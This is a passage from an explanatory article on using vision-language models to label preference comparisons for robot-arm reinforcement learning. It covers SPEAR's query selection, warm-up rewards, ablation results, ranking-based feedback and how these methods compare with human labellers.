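All the frames come from successful attempts, so poor behaviour can't explain the abstentions on close pairs. But a later frame in a demonstration usually shows more progress, whereas two frames of an untrained arm can be 30 steps apart and show the arm equally far from the handle.

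### Choosing questions the model can answer

SPEAR uses a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will answer. The network compares the two images as wholes and also patch by patch, because a summary of the whole image can miss a detail such as a slightly open gripper. It learns from the model's earlier answers and abstentions, and keeps learning as the robot's behaviour changes. The software then scores each possible pair $\xi$ by

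$$D(\xi)\cdot \text{Info}(\xi),$$

where $D(\xi)$ is the predicted chance of an answer and $\text{Info}(\xi)$ is the information gain described earlier. Suppose one pair would give 0.7 bits but has a 20% chance of an answer, while another would give 0.3 bits and has a 90% chance. Their scores are 0.14 and 0.27, so the software picks the second pair, although information gain alone would favour the first. It also spreads its choices over dissimilar pairs so that a batch doesn't repeat one good question.

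$D$ predicts only whether the model will answer, not whether it will be right. This seems to be enough, since the five models were also more accurate on the pairs they answered more often.

To measure the savings, Wu and colleagues trained policies on the drawer task until they succeeded 30% of the time:

| | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR's choice of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Abstentions | 55.5% | 29.6% |
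| Usable answers | 729 | 676 |
| Time per query | 29.9 seconds | 31.4 seconds |
| Total time | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

Both methods needed about 700 usable answers, so SPEAR saved time almost entirely by asking fewer questions that the model couldn't answer. The total times equal the query time plus about two minutes per batch for training $D$, so they appear to leave out the time the robot spent practicing.

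A person taking 7 seconds per query could have answered all 1,640 queries in 3.2 hours. These models were slower than people, and the experiments ran on eight data-centre processors. Labels from the models take little human time, but they require enough computing that wasted queries still matter.

### Getting the arm to the drawer first

SPEAR's other part handles the case where the images contain no good pairs. Before training, the vision-language model writes a short program that computes a rough reward from things the robot could measure, such as the distance between the gripper and the handle. The policy trains on this reward at first, while the vision-language model answers queries and the reward model learns from the answers. Once the rough reward has not risen for a set number of episodes, the policy switches to the learned reward.

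The software alternates stretches of the learned policy with stretches of random movement to keep the policy from settling into a narrow routine after the switch. The probability of a random stretch is inversely proportional to the square root of the episode number, so it is half as high at episode 100 as at episode 25.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRIMT* that early queries would remain ambiguous even if a model judged them as well as a human expert. They therefore have a language model write varied example movements for the task before training begins. The examples don't have to be good, since they are only meant to provide something worth comparing.

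SPEAR's ablations, which remove or replace one part of the method at a time, show how much each part contributes on the drawer task:

| Part tested | Version | Success midway | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of queries | Random | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| | Uncertainty only | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| | Predicted chance of an answer only | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| | Both combined | 58.4% | 80.7% |
| Exploration | Baseline | 1.7% | 24.8% |
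| | Warm-up reward | 39.8% | 67.0% |
| | Alternating random exploration | 26.1% | 73.6% |
| | Both combined | 92.7% | 88.3% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty alone was barely better than choosing at random, as the theory of near-ties would predict. Choosing only pairs that the model could answer helped far more. Adding information gain mostly sped up learning, and the final difference between 69.7% and 80.7% could be due to chance because the runs varied so much.

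The exploration results suggest that more varied behavior can help even when it is no more competent. Random movement doesn't make an arm better at opening drawers, but alternating it with the learned policy nearly tripled final success. Hejna and Sadigh had found undirected exploration of little use for robot arms. It may have helped here because the random movements started wherever the learned policy had brought the arm, perhaps often near the handle. The random movements also gave the policy more varied experience to learn from, so better preference questions may explain only part of the gain.

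The ablations used a simulated labeller because running the real models for every version would have been too expensive. Wu and colleagues fitted its abstentions and errors to the average behaviour of the five models, using the difference in true return as a stand-in for visible difference. The labeller abstains on near-ties by design, which favours any method that avoids them. It also can't represent cases where two clips differ greatly in true return but the camera doesn't show the difference.

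In the main experiments, which used a real vision-language model, SPEAR reached an average final success rate of 88.9% on six simulated tasks, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. PEBBLE, with a perfect scripted teacher and the same query schedule, reached 51.4%. On the drawer task, SPEAR reached 86.4%, RL-VLM-F 33.9% and PEBBLE 10.0%. PEBBLE's labels were free of errors and abstentions, so its low success rate on that task can't be due to label quality. The model-written reward reached 34.8% on the drawer task when used alone, so it wasn't enough to replace the comparisons.

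### On a real robot

Wu and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on a real Mobile ALOHA arm, with a smaller vision-language model answering the queries. Training converged after 720 comparisons for opening a drawer, 660 for opening a window and 500 for pushing a ball. The paper gives no success rates for these policies and no results for another method on the same robot.

The drawer run took 18,200 steps of about a second each, or just over five hours. A person put the objects back by hand between its 364 episodes. Answering 720 queries at 7 seconds each would take a person 84 minutes, so replacing the labeller removed the smaller part of the human work.

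The software also kept the arm inside a safe region and penalised movements that obstacles blocked. A smaller workspace, like the gripper's starting position in RL-VLM-F, probably makes it easier for an untrained arm to bump into something relevant.

### Ranking several images at once

A single query could also carry more information if the model ranked several images. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had a model rank three to five images at a time and fitted the reward model with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. If the reward model gives three images the scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the predicted probability that the first comes out best and the third worst is

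$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}.$$

The first factor is the chance of picking image 1 from all three, and the second is the chance of picking image 2 from the remaining two.

Katkuri and colleagues still needed a warm-up, in which the policy trained on PEBBLE's exploration reward for the first 9,000 of 100,000 steps, without any preference queries. Without the warm-up, the first query could have drawn on only about one attempt, with little variety to rank. They concede that such unguided movement would be a problem on a real robot.

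Rankings weren't reliably better than pairs. Policies trained with the best ranking size opened the drawer in 86% of attempts, compared with 92% for RL-VLM-F. They did better at closing a door, succeeding in 54% of attempts compared with 39%, but success varied widely across the five runs of each method.

The choice of images made a larger difference. In a test with only one ranking of three images per round, choosing images at random gave an average success rate of 27% on the drawer task, while choosing them from different stages of progress gave 93%. The second method took 182 calls to the model, while RL-VLM-F took 1,456 to reach 92%. Each version had only three runs, but the result fits SPEAR's ablations. The prompt also required a complete ranking even if the differences were subtle, so the model would have guessed between similar images instead of abstaining.

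### How accurate the labels need to be

All these methods train the policy directly on the learned reward, so wrong labels can teach it the wrong behaviour. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* instead uses the labels to speed up learning from a reward that is already known. The robot earns 1 point for each step in which the object is at its goal and 0 otherwise. The learned score of a situation, $\Phi(s)$, only adds guidance along the way:

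$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $R$ is the known reward, $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after an action, and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. An arm gains by moving somewhere with a higher score and loses by moving back. If the score is set to zero at the end of every attempt, the discounted gains and losses add up to $-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$ whatever the arm does. The guidance can therefore make learning faster or slower, but it can't change which policy is best.

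The paper tests how accurate the labels need to be by flipping a fixed share of a scripted teacher's labels on a door-opening task, with 20 runs per setting. Labels that were right only 60% of the time still sped up learning. When accuracy was below 50%, policies at first did worse than those trained on the known reward alone, but they later did better, even when every label was wrong. The paper suggests that misguided exploration may still be more useful than no exploration.

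A fairly small vision-language model fell below the 60% mark on all four simulated arm tasks for which the paper measured its accuracy. It scored about 59% on pressing a button and 48% on opening a drawer, where always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. The images came from expert attempts, so an untrained policy didn't cause the poor accuracy. On each task, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whatever the images showed. It abstained on at most 1% of pairs, whereas the models in SPEAR's tests abstained on most of the closest pairs. The models and prompts differed, but forced guesses on similar images probably account for some of the errors.

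This tolerance for errors depends on having a sensor or program that detects success. People often use comparisons because they can't write a reward for what they want, and then wrong labels can still change what the robot learns to do.

### What carries over to people

People and models both have trouble choosing when two attempts are similar. In the study with the four-legged robot, people couldn't decide on about 60% of the closest pairs, and the five models abstained on 76% of theirs, although the two studies measured closeness differently. Low quality doesn't always prevent people from choosing. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can tell two failed attempts apart if one made more progress.

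For the button task, Katkuri and colleagues told the model to judge the object's state first and use the gripper's distance only to break ties, a rule like the earlier one for the drawer. A person could also follow this rule from the first query.

SPEAR's warm-up reward should also transfer easily, because it doesn't depend on who answers the queries. Its way of choosing pairs would be harder to transfer, because the predictor learned from 40 new responses every 10,000 steps, or about 4,000 in a million-step run, and many human studies collect only a few hundred. The predictor would also need to learn what a person can see, which may differ from what a model can see.

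Vision-language models can't supply personal taste unless someone describes it. *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) tests whether they can pick the robot path that fits a written request, such as a smooth path or one that stays away from a lamp. That ability would help a user who can describe her preference, but comparisons are also meant for people who recognise what they like only when they see it. Single images also limit these models because they don't show speed or smoothness.

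As Katkuri and colleagues note, models don't get tired. A long series of useless early queries uses computing time, but it doesn't make a model's later answers less careful, as it might a person's. But asking the same model again won't correct a systematic error. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions to find tasks that their models could judge, and one model with 8 billion parameters never produced a successful policy on a simple reaching task.

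People and models could also share the labeling. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) uses automatic labels and sends uncertain cases to an oracle, which stands in for a person. The method matched or exceeded PEBBLE's performance with 50–80% fewer oracle labels. With an early policy, though, a label may be uncertain because the two clips are nearly the same, in which case the person would get the questions they are least able to answer.
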